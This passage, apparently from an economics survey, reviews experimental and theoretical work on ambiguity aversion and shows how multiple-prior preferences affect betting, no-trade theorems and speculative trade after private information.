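Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2014), in *Estimating ambiguity aversion in a portfolio choice experiment*, asked 154 students and staff at Berkeley to make 50 decisions each. In each decision, the subject divided a budget among three accounts, and the computer then picked one and paid out what she had put in it. She knew that one account had a 1/3 chance of being picked and that the other two shared the remaining 2/3 in an unknown proportion. The prices of the accounts changed at random from one decision to the next.

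A subject could remove all ambiguity by putting equal amounts in the two ambiguous accounts. This choice corresponds to the zero position in Dow and Werlang's theorem. If her preferences have a kink there, she will hold equal amounts over a range of relative prices. If they are smooth, she will do so at only one relative price, which randomly drawn prices will almost never equal.

Ahn and colleagues excluded portfolios that avoided all risk or left an account nearly empty. In 32.4 percent of the rest, the two ambiguous accounts were close to equal, each holding 45 to 55 percent of their combined tokens. This counts against smooth preferences. But each ambiguous account was also close to equal with the account of known probability, in 26.4 and 28.2 percent of portfolios. Near-equal holdings are therefore only somewhat less common where ambiguity alone cannot explain them, as one would expect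 under rank-dependent utility.

The estimates for individuals are also modest. In the kinked model, a parameter α gives the share of the unknown 2/3 probability that a subject assigns to whichever ambiguous account pays less. An expected-utility maximizer with even beliefs has an α of 0.5. The formula implies that a subject with an α above 0.5 holds equal amounts of the two accounts as long as each account's price is between 1 − α and α of their combined price. At the median estimate of 0.506, this range is negligible, from 49.4 to 50.6 percent. At the ninetieth percentile, where α is 0.632, it runs from about 37 to 63 percent.

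By this measure, 38 of the 154 subjects were significantly averse to ambiguity and 15 sought it. When Ahn and colleagues also allowed for rank dependence, they found only 16 ambiguity-averse subjects and could not reject expected utility for 99. Some of those 99 may still not maximize expected utility, because a small kink could go undetected in 50 decisions made with some error. Ahn and colleagues contrast their result with a 2007 experiment by Halevy, in which only 28 of 142 subjects behaved as if neutral to ambiguity, and point out that Halevy's method did not allow for random error in choices.

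The design of Ahn and colleagues' experiment rules out hidden information as a reason for caution, except in the form of Morris's rule of thumb. A computer set the prices at random, and nobody was on the other side of the trade. The experiment also gives some evidence against Bewley. The pointer subjects used to choose started from a random place each time, so if they had left it where it started, their choices would have been scattered instead of bunched. Their choices also came close to what a complete and consistent ranking would produce. On average, Ahn and colleagues had to shrink the budgets by only 5.5 percent to remove every contradiction.

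Bossaerts, Ghirardato and colleagues (2010) ran a market experiment that comes closer to the setting of the theorem. In *Ambiguity in asset markets*, they studied trading in assets when the probabilities of some states were unknown. They report that people who are sufficiently averse to ambiguity refuse to hold an ambiguous portfolio over whole ranges of prices, and that attitudes to ambiguity vary widely. Refusal over a range is evidence against both expected utility and smooth ambiguity preferences. It is weaker evidence against explanations based on hidden information, because the participants traded with one another. Ahn and colleagues also caution that an experimenter cannot observe the beliefs behind trades in a market.

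### Evidence for smooth preferences

Cubitt, van de Kuilen and Mukerji (2019), in *Discriminating Between Models of Ambiguity Attitude*, tested the worst-case reasoning behind maxmin expected utility and found evidence against it. They offered 97 students at Tilburg University bets on a card from a ten-card deck. Either one or four of the five black cards were spades, and either one or four of the five red cards were hearts. A separate draw from a bag determined each number, and the students did not know the mix of balls in the bag.

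One bet paid €20 for a spade, and another paid €20 for a heart. A third, the mixed bet, paid €20 if the card was of either suit and a die then came up even. In the worst case there is one spade and one heart, and each bet has a 10 percent chance of winning. Someone who looks only at the worst case should therefore value the three bets equally, and so should someone who weighs the worst case against the best. An ambiguity-averse person with smooth preferences should prefer the mixed bet, because there may be many hearts when there are few spades.

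Of the 31 students whom Cubitt and colleagues classed as ambiguity-averse, 21 valued the mixed bet more than the other bets, 3 valued it the same, and 7 valued it less. On average, the 31 valued it €1.06 more. When a single draw fixed the numbers of both spades and hearts, so that the two suits were scarce or plentiful together, the difference was only €0.12. Among all 47 students who were averse to ambiguity or drawn to it, 57 percent behaved as the smooth model predicts on the direct comparison, and 9 percent behaved as the worst-and-best-case model predicts. Sorting the students at random would have matched each prediction a third of the time.

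These results are evidence against the idea that people judge a bet only by its extremes, but they do not show that people lack a no-trade interval, because Cubitt and colleagues did not test for one by varying an asset's price. A person can have a kink at zero and still value the mixed bet. In Anthropelos and Schneider's model, for example, the standard-deviation penalty that produces the range also falls when a person spreads a stake over different states. Such preferences could explain both the bunching at Berkeley and the taste for mixing at Tilburg.

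Cubitt and colleagues also ran a follow-up with 86 students, in which they publicly filled the bag with equal numbers of each kind of ball. All the odds were now known, but students had to combine two stages to work them out, and 20 still preferred a bet whose chances did not depend on the bag to one whose chances did. The researchers had used the same comparison to identify ambiguity aversion in the main experiment, so some apparent ambiguity aversion may be a dislike of odds that come in stages.

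Both experiments may also understate ambiguity aversion because each subject received the outcome of only one decision, picked at random. *Randomize at your own Risk* gives the example of a subject who bets on an event in one decision and against it in another. If a coin flip determines which decision counts, she wins with probability one half whether or not the event occurs, so the payment rule has removed the ambiguity. It does so only if she considers her decisions together. Subjects who faced 50 different budgets, or hundreds of choices between a bet and a sum of money, may well have considered them one at a time.

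### Investors outside the laboratory

Dimmock and colleagues (2016), in *Ambiguity Aversion and Household Portfolio Choice Puzzles*, asked a representative sample of American households questions based on Ellsberg's urns and compared the answers with what the households owned. People who were more averse to ambiguity were less likely to own stocks. In a Dutch survey published the same year, Dimmock, Kouwenberg and Wakker found this link only among people who regarded stock returns as highly ambiguous. They also found that people who tend to treat unknown chances as fifty-fifty, a different trait from ambiguity aversion, were less likely to own stocks.

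The Dutch result fits the theory better than it may seem to, because ambiguity aversion should keep people out of a market only if they see ambiguity in it. The surveys also measure something other than fear of hidden information, since the urn questions involve no better-informed trader. But they can't distinguish a kink in preferences from smooth preferences combined with a small fee. And the fact that a household owns no stocks doesn't show whether it would have refused to sell them short.

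Bianchi and Tallon (2019) matched French investors' survey answers to records of their portfolios. The more ambiguity-averse investors took more risk because they diversified less and favored domestic stocks. They also traded actively, adjusting their portfolios in ways that kept their exposure to risk fairly steady. One would not expect this active trading if ambiguity aversion mainly discouraged people from trading. However, the investors in the study already held financial products, so the results reveal little about why others stay out of the market.

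## What ambiguity aversion implies for people who disagree

Suppose Ann thinks the probability of H is between 0.4 and 0.7, and Bob thinks it is between 0.6 and 0.8. Each judges a bet by its worst case over their own range, has certain wealth, and has no private information. They can bet by trading a contract that pays $1 if H occurs. By Dow and Werlang's theorem, Ann buys the contract below 40 cents and sells it short above 70 cents, while Bob buys below 60 cents and sells short above 80 cents.

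No price suits them both. At 50 cents Bob wants to buy but Ann won't sell, and at 75 cents Ann wants to sell but Bob won't buy. Between 60 and 70 cents, neither wants to trade. If they maximized expected utility using the midpoints of their ranges, 0.55 and 0.7, they would bet with each other at any price between 55 and 70 cents.

If Bob's range rises to 0.75 to 0.9, he buys at any price below 75 cents, so he and Ann bet at any price between 70 and 75 cents. At 72 cents, Ann expects to make at least 2 cents under every probability she considers, and Bob at least 3 cents under every one he considers. The two cases differ because Ann's and Bob's ranges at first overlapped from 0.6 to 0.7 and now don't overlap.

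### One shared prior is enough

Billot, Chateauneuf and colleagues (1999) proved in *Sharing Beliefs*, published in *Econometrica* in 2000, that the same rule holds for any number of people and states. Each person in their model has maxmin expected utility with a closed, convex set of priors, and every prior gives every state a positive probability. Everyone is strictly risk-averse, with a smooth utility function. The group's total wealth is the same in every state (no aggregate uncertainty), so the group has no losses to share and anyone who takes on an uncertain asset is betting.

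Under these conditions, full insurance, in which each person ends with the same wealth whatever happens, is efficient exactly when everyone shares at least one prior. In that case, people who start with certain wealth cannot find a bet that helps one of them without hurting another. If no prior is common to everyone, some of them can always find a bet that benefits everyone who takes part.

A shared prior rules out betting. Suppose Ann and Bob have made a bet, though both consider a probability of 0.65 possible. They could instead cancel it and each take for certain the average wealth the bet would have left them, calculated at 0.65. These averages add up to the group's total wealth, so the two can afford them. Ann's worst-case expected utility from the bet is no higher than her expected utility from it at 0.65, and because she is risk-averse, she gets still more utility from the certain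 average. The same is true of Bob, so both gain by canceling.

For the converse, suppose Ann and Bob share no prior. Their sets of priors are closed, bounded and convex, so by a standard theorem of geometry a flat boundary separates them. That boundary corresponds to an asset whose expected payoff is above some number c under all of one person's priors and below c under all of the other's. If the first person buys the asset from the second at a price of c, both expect to gain under every prior they consider. Although both are risk-averse, they still gain if the stake is small enough. For larger groups, Billot and colleagues had to prove a new separation theorem, which guarantees that there are payments that sum to zero and attract everyone taking part.

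Billot and colleagues credit Dow and Werlang with the "early intuition" that a shared prior prevents betting, an intuition Tallon and Dana each developed in 1998. Their main contribution is the converse. The result also holds for Bewley's investors, who judge a bet against certain wealth as maxmin investors do, and for investors with convex capacities whose cores have a distribution in common. The same four economists extended the result in *Sharing beliefs and the absence of betting in the Choquet expected utility model* (2002), showing that full insurance in a large economy is efficient exactly when the cores intersect.

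### What a missing bet reveals

An expected-utility maximizer has only one prior, so two of them share a prior only if their priors are identical. If they don't bet, they must agree about the probability, apart from any difference too small to cover the cost of betting. Billot and colleagues doubt that people agree about everything they don't bet on, and they treat the rarity of bets as evidence against the standard theory. If people are averse to ambiguity, the absence of a bet shows only that their beliefs overlap. Ann and Bob's first pair of ranges is in what Billot and colleagues call a "grey area" between agreeing and disagreeing.

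This weakens the classical inference that people have a common prior if there is no agreeable bet between them. An economist who observes that Ann and Bob don't bet, and so models them as having identical beliefs, has assumed away a disagreement that may affect other choices, such as what each would do with an ambiguous inheritance.

Two people can disagree about the probability of H and still not bet on it. They bet only if the midpoints of their ranges differ by more than half the combined width of the ranges. In the first case, Ann's range is 0.3 wide and Bob's is 0.2, so their midpoints would have to be more than 0.25 apart, but they are only 0.15 apart.

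Real ranges may be much narrower. The median subject in Ahn and colleagues' Berkeley experiment behaved as if her range were about 1.2 percentage points wide, and two people like her would bet once their midpoints were more than 1.2 points apart. Two people at the ninetieth percentile could differ by about 26 points without betting. If these estimates carry over to everyday bets, ambiguity aversion can explain why some people who disagree don't bet, but not why bets are so rare.

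### Groups and complicated bets

With only two states, if every two members' probability ranges overlap, then all the ranges share a common point, so a group has a bet available only if two of its members do. This can fail with three states. For example, in a three-horse race, Ann is sure that the first horse has at most a 30 percent chance of winning, Bob is sure of the same about the second, and Carol about the third. Each gives every horse at least a 5 percent chance and has no other opinion about the race.

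Any two of them share a prior. Ann and Bob, for example, can both accept chances of 30, 30 and 40 percent, so they won't bet with each other. But all three can't be right, because three chances of at most 30 percent add up to at most 90 percent. Suppose they agree that whoever doubted the winning horse will pay $1 to each of the others. Each then loses $2 with a probability of at most 0.3 and otherwise wins $1. The expected gain is at least 10 cents each, so all three accept if the stakes are small enough.

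Their agreement amounts to three two-person bets, none of which they would make separately. In one, Ann pays Bob $1 if the first horse wins and he pays her $1 if the second does. Her worst case is a 30 percent chance of paying and a 5 percent chance of receiving, an expected loss of 25 cents. Once she has a similar bet with Carol, she no longer cares how the remaining chance divides between the other two horses, since she wins $1 if either of them wins.

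Two people can also sometimes trade even when they cannot bet on any single event. Kajii and Ui (2004; published in the *Journal of Economic Theory* in 2006) prove in *Agreeable Bets with Multiple Priors* that two maxmin agents can bet on an event only if one agent's highest probability for it is below the other's lowest. In their three-state example, the first agent considers every mixture of the distributions (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), while the second is sure of (0.3, 0.25, 0.45). The second agent's probability for each event is within the first agent's range, so they cannot bet on any event.

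They still share no prior, because the first agent is sure that states 1 and 2 are equally likely and the second is not. They can therefore trade an asset that pays $1 in state 1 and costs its owner $1 in state 2. The first agent values it at exactly zero and the second at 5 cents, so both gain if the second buys it for 2.5 cents.

An observer who looked only for simple bets would therefore miss some disagreements. Kajii and Ui show that this cannot happen when each agent's set of priors is the core of a convex capacity, as in Dow and Werlang's model. Two such agents who share no prior always disagree enough about some event to bet on it.

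Echenique and Pourbabaee (2024), in *Individual and Collective Welfare in Risk Sharing with Many States*, consider two people who could trade so profitably that both would still be better off after losing a fraction ε of their wealth in every state. They show that at least one person's set of priors must then take up at most ½e^(−cε√d) of the volume of the space of all probability distributions, where d is the number of states and c is a fixed positive number. They conclude that, when there are many states, a substantial gain from trade requires at least one person to be close to neutral toward ambiguity.

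But volume can be a misleading measure of ambiguity. Suppose there are 21 states, and a person considers every distribution that is an equal mixture of the uniform distribution and some other distribution. Her set takes up about a millionth of the space of distributions, but her probability for an event containing ten of the states still ranges from about 24 to 74 percent. Echenique and Pourbabaee bound the width of this range only by also assuming that the set is equally wide in every direction.

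### Trade after private information arrives

The discussion so far has assumed that nobody receives private information. When people do, ambiguity aversion can undermine Milgrom and Stokey's no-trade theorem, even though it discourages betting.

Dow, Werlang and Madrigal (1990), in *Preferences, common knowledge and speculative trade*, study complete markets, in which people can trade contracts on every state. They show that the no-trade theorem requires traders' preferences to be additive across states, meaning that a plan's value is the sum of separate values for what it pays in each state. Traders don't have to agree about probabilities or about what the information means, or even be risk-averse. They also prove that if the no-trade result holds, additive utility functions can represent the traders' preferences. Schmeidler's preferences are not additive, because the weight on a state depends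 on how its payoff ranks among the others. With such preferences, new information alone can set off trade.

If Ann's preferences are additive, her gains in separate situations add up, so if she would want a trade whatever she learned, she must already want it before learning anything. If the same is true of everyone else, they would have made the trade at the start. Without additivity, Ann may refuse a trade now even though she knows she will want it after any possible news.

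Halevy calls this a failure of dynamic consistency, the requirement that a person's choices after receiving news match the plans she made before it. He illustrates the failure with a subject who makes Ellsberg's choices, preferring the known urn for bets on either color. Someone draws a ball from each urn, and the subject learns that one is red and the other black, but not which came from which urn.

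A bet on red from the known urn now wins exactly when a bet on black from the unknown urn does. If she prefers these two bets to the bets on black from the known urn and red from the unknown urn, she contradicts her earlier preference for betting on black from the known urn. If she prefers the other two, she contradicts her earlier preference for betting on red from the known urn. Being indifferent contradicts both. The news rules out only cases in which two bets on the same color would both have won or both have lost.

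Halevy disputes Dow and colleagues' view that the trade results from asymmetric information. In his example, two people receive the same news and still trade because their preferences change when it arrives. He also considers their point about beliefs less general than it looks. If each state can produce only one signal, everyone automatically agrees on how likely each signal is in each state, as Milgrom and Stokey required.

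### How people update

*Interim Efficient Allocations under Uncertainty* (Kajii and Ui, 2007) gives an example of how such a trade can arise with the asset that pays 1 in state L and 3 in state H. Suppose Ann owns this asset and Bob has the opposite holding, which pays 3 in L and 1 in H. Both are risk-neutral, and both know that H has a probability of 2/3. Ann will privately receive a report marked A or B. The two reports are equally likely in state L, but nobody knows how likely each is in state H. The probability that H occurs and the report is A could be anything from 1/6 to 1/2.

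Before the report, Ann values her asset at about 2.33 and Bob values his at about 1.67. These values add up to 4, which is all they have between them, so no trade can help both. Whether the report is A or B, Ann's probability for H could then be anything from 1/2 to 3/4. Her worst case is now 1/2, so she values the asset at only 2. If she exchanges her holding for a guaranteed 2.2 and Bob exchanges his for a guaranteed 1.8, both gain. Ann would have refused this trade before the report, although she knew that either report would make her accept it.

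Kajii and Ui give a condition on posteriors, the probabilities people hold after their news, that rules out trades that benefit everyone whatever each has learned. Each person has a set of posteriors, made up of every posterior she could hold after any news and all mixtures of these. If traders are risk-neutral and have Bewley's preferences, such trades are impossible exactly when all these sets share a distribution. For maxmin traders, Kajii and Ui found only a sufficient condition in the general case.

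*Interim efficiency with MEU-preferences* (Martins-da-Rocha, 2010) gives the exact condition for when maxmin traders can trade. If they are risk-neutral, the condition depends only on the posteriors that are worst for each person's current holdings. Ann's worst posterior gives H a probability of 1/2 after either report, so every mixture of the two does too. Bob's worst posteriors and their mixtures all give H a probability of 2/3. Ann and Bob can trade because these two sets of posteriors don't overlap.

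The outcome changes if Ann and Bob start with certain wealth. Their holdings are then worth the same under every posterior, so they consider all the posteriors when evaluating a trade. If each person applies Bayes' rule to every prior, each original prior is a mixture of its own updated versions. People who shared a prior before the news therefore still have one in common afterward, and Kajii and Ui prove that they do not trade. Under this updating rule, ambiguity aversion permits new trade only among people who were already exposed to uncertainty.

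Even people whose wealth is certain may start betting if they instead use maximum-likelihood updating, in which a person keeps only the priors that gave her news the highest probability and applies Bayes' rule to those. If Ann's report is A, she keeps the prior under which H and A occur together with probability 1/2, and concludes that H has a probability of 3/4. She likewise reaches 3/4 if the report is B. Bob has seen nothing and stays at 2/3. Although they began with the same set of priors and each can work out the other's conclusion, they will now bet on H at any price between about 67 and 75 cents.

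Ann and Bob have thus agreed to disagree, which Aumann's theorem rules out for people with a single common prior. Carvajal and Correia-da-Silva (2010), in *Agreeing to Disagree with Multiple Priors*, show that how far people can disagree depends on the updating rule. If two people's sets of priors are closed, connected and overlapping, and both update every prior, then their sets of posterior probabilities for an event must overlap whenever those posterior sets are common knowledge. The posterior sets need not overlap under maximum-likelihood updating. In one of their examples, two people share a prior and receive identical news, but one becomes certain that an event has occurred and the other that it has not.

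In *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures*, Pacuit and Yang (2025) prove versions of the agreement theorem for measures of belief that need not be probabilities. Their conditions also include a form of additivity, which requires the plausibility that either of two mutually exclusive events occurs to depend only on the plausibility of each. Capacities generally violate this condition.

### Keeping to a plan

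Ann could avoid these reversals by letting her preferences depend on outcomes that the news has ruled out. Halevy argues that even this may not prevent trade. In his example, Eve has $100 for certain, and Dan has $200 if the ball from Ellsberg's unknown urn is red and $50 if it is black. Eve values Dan's holding at $87.50, so she won't swap. She then privately sees the ball from the known urn. She still counts the cases she has ruled out as paying $100, so the swap now exposes her to only half as much uncertainty, and she values it at $102.50. Dan values his holding at $95, so he accepts her $100.

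But the example depends on Eve's unusual dislike of mixing plans. She values the swap at $102.50 whichever color she sees, yet the weights behind those figures imply a value of only $93.75 for an equal mixture of the two resulting plans. Her capacity is therefore not convex, so she isn't averse to ambiguity in Dow and Werlang's sense.

For people who do like mixing, Galanis (2019), in *Speculative Trade and the Value of Public Information*, shows that a weak form of dynamic consistency is enough to prevent such trade. Suppose a person prefers her plan to an alternative that differs from it only if a certain event occurs, and also prefers it to every mixture of the two. The condition requires that she not prefer the alternative after learning that the event has occurred. If everyone meets this condition, private information alone never leads to trade. If even one person violates it, as Ann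 does when she accepts 2.2 for her asset, private information alone leads to trade in some economies.

A maxmin investor can satisfy the rule if her set of priors allows for every combination of the posteriors she might later have. Kajii and Ui explain that Epstein and Schneider, and separately Wakai, showed that such investors are dynamically consistent, which restores the no-trade theorem. Ann would have to consider from the start that H might have a probability of 1/2 after either report, and so 1/2 overall. She would then value the asset at 2 before any report arrived, but she could no longer treat the probability of H as a known 2/3.
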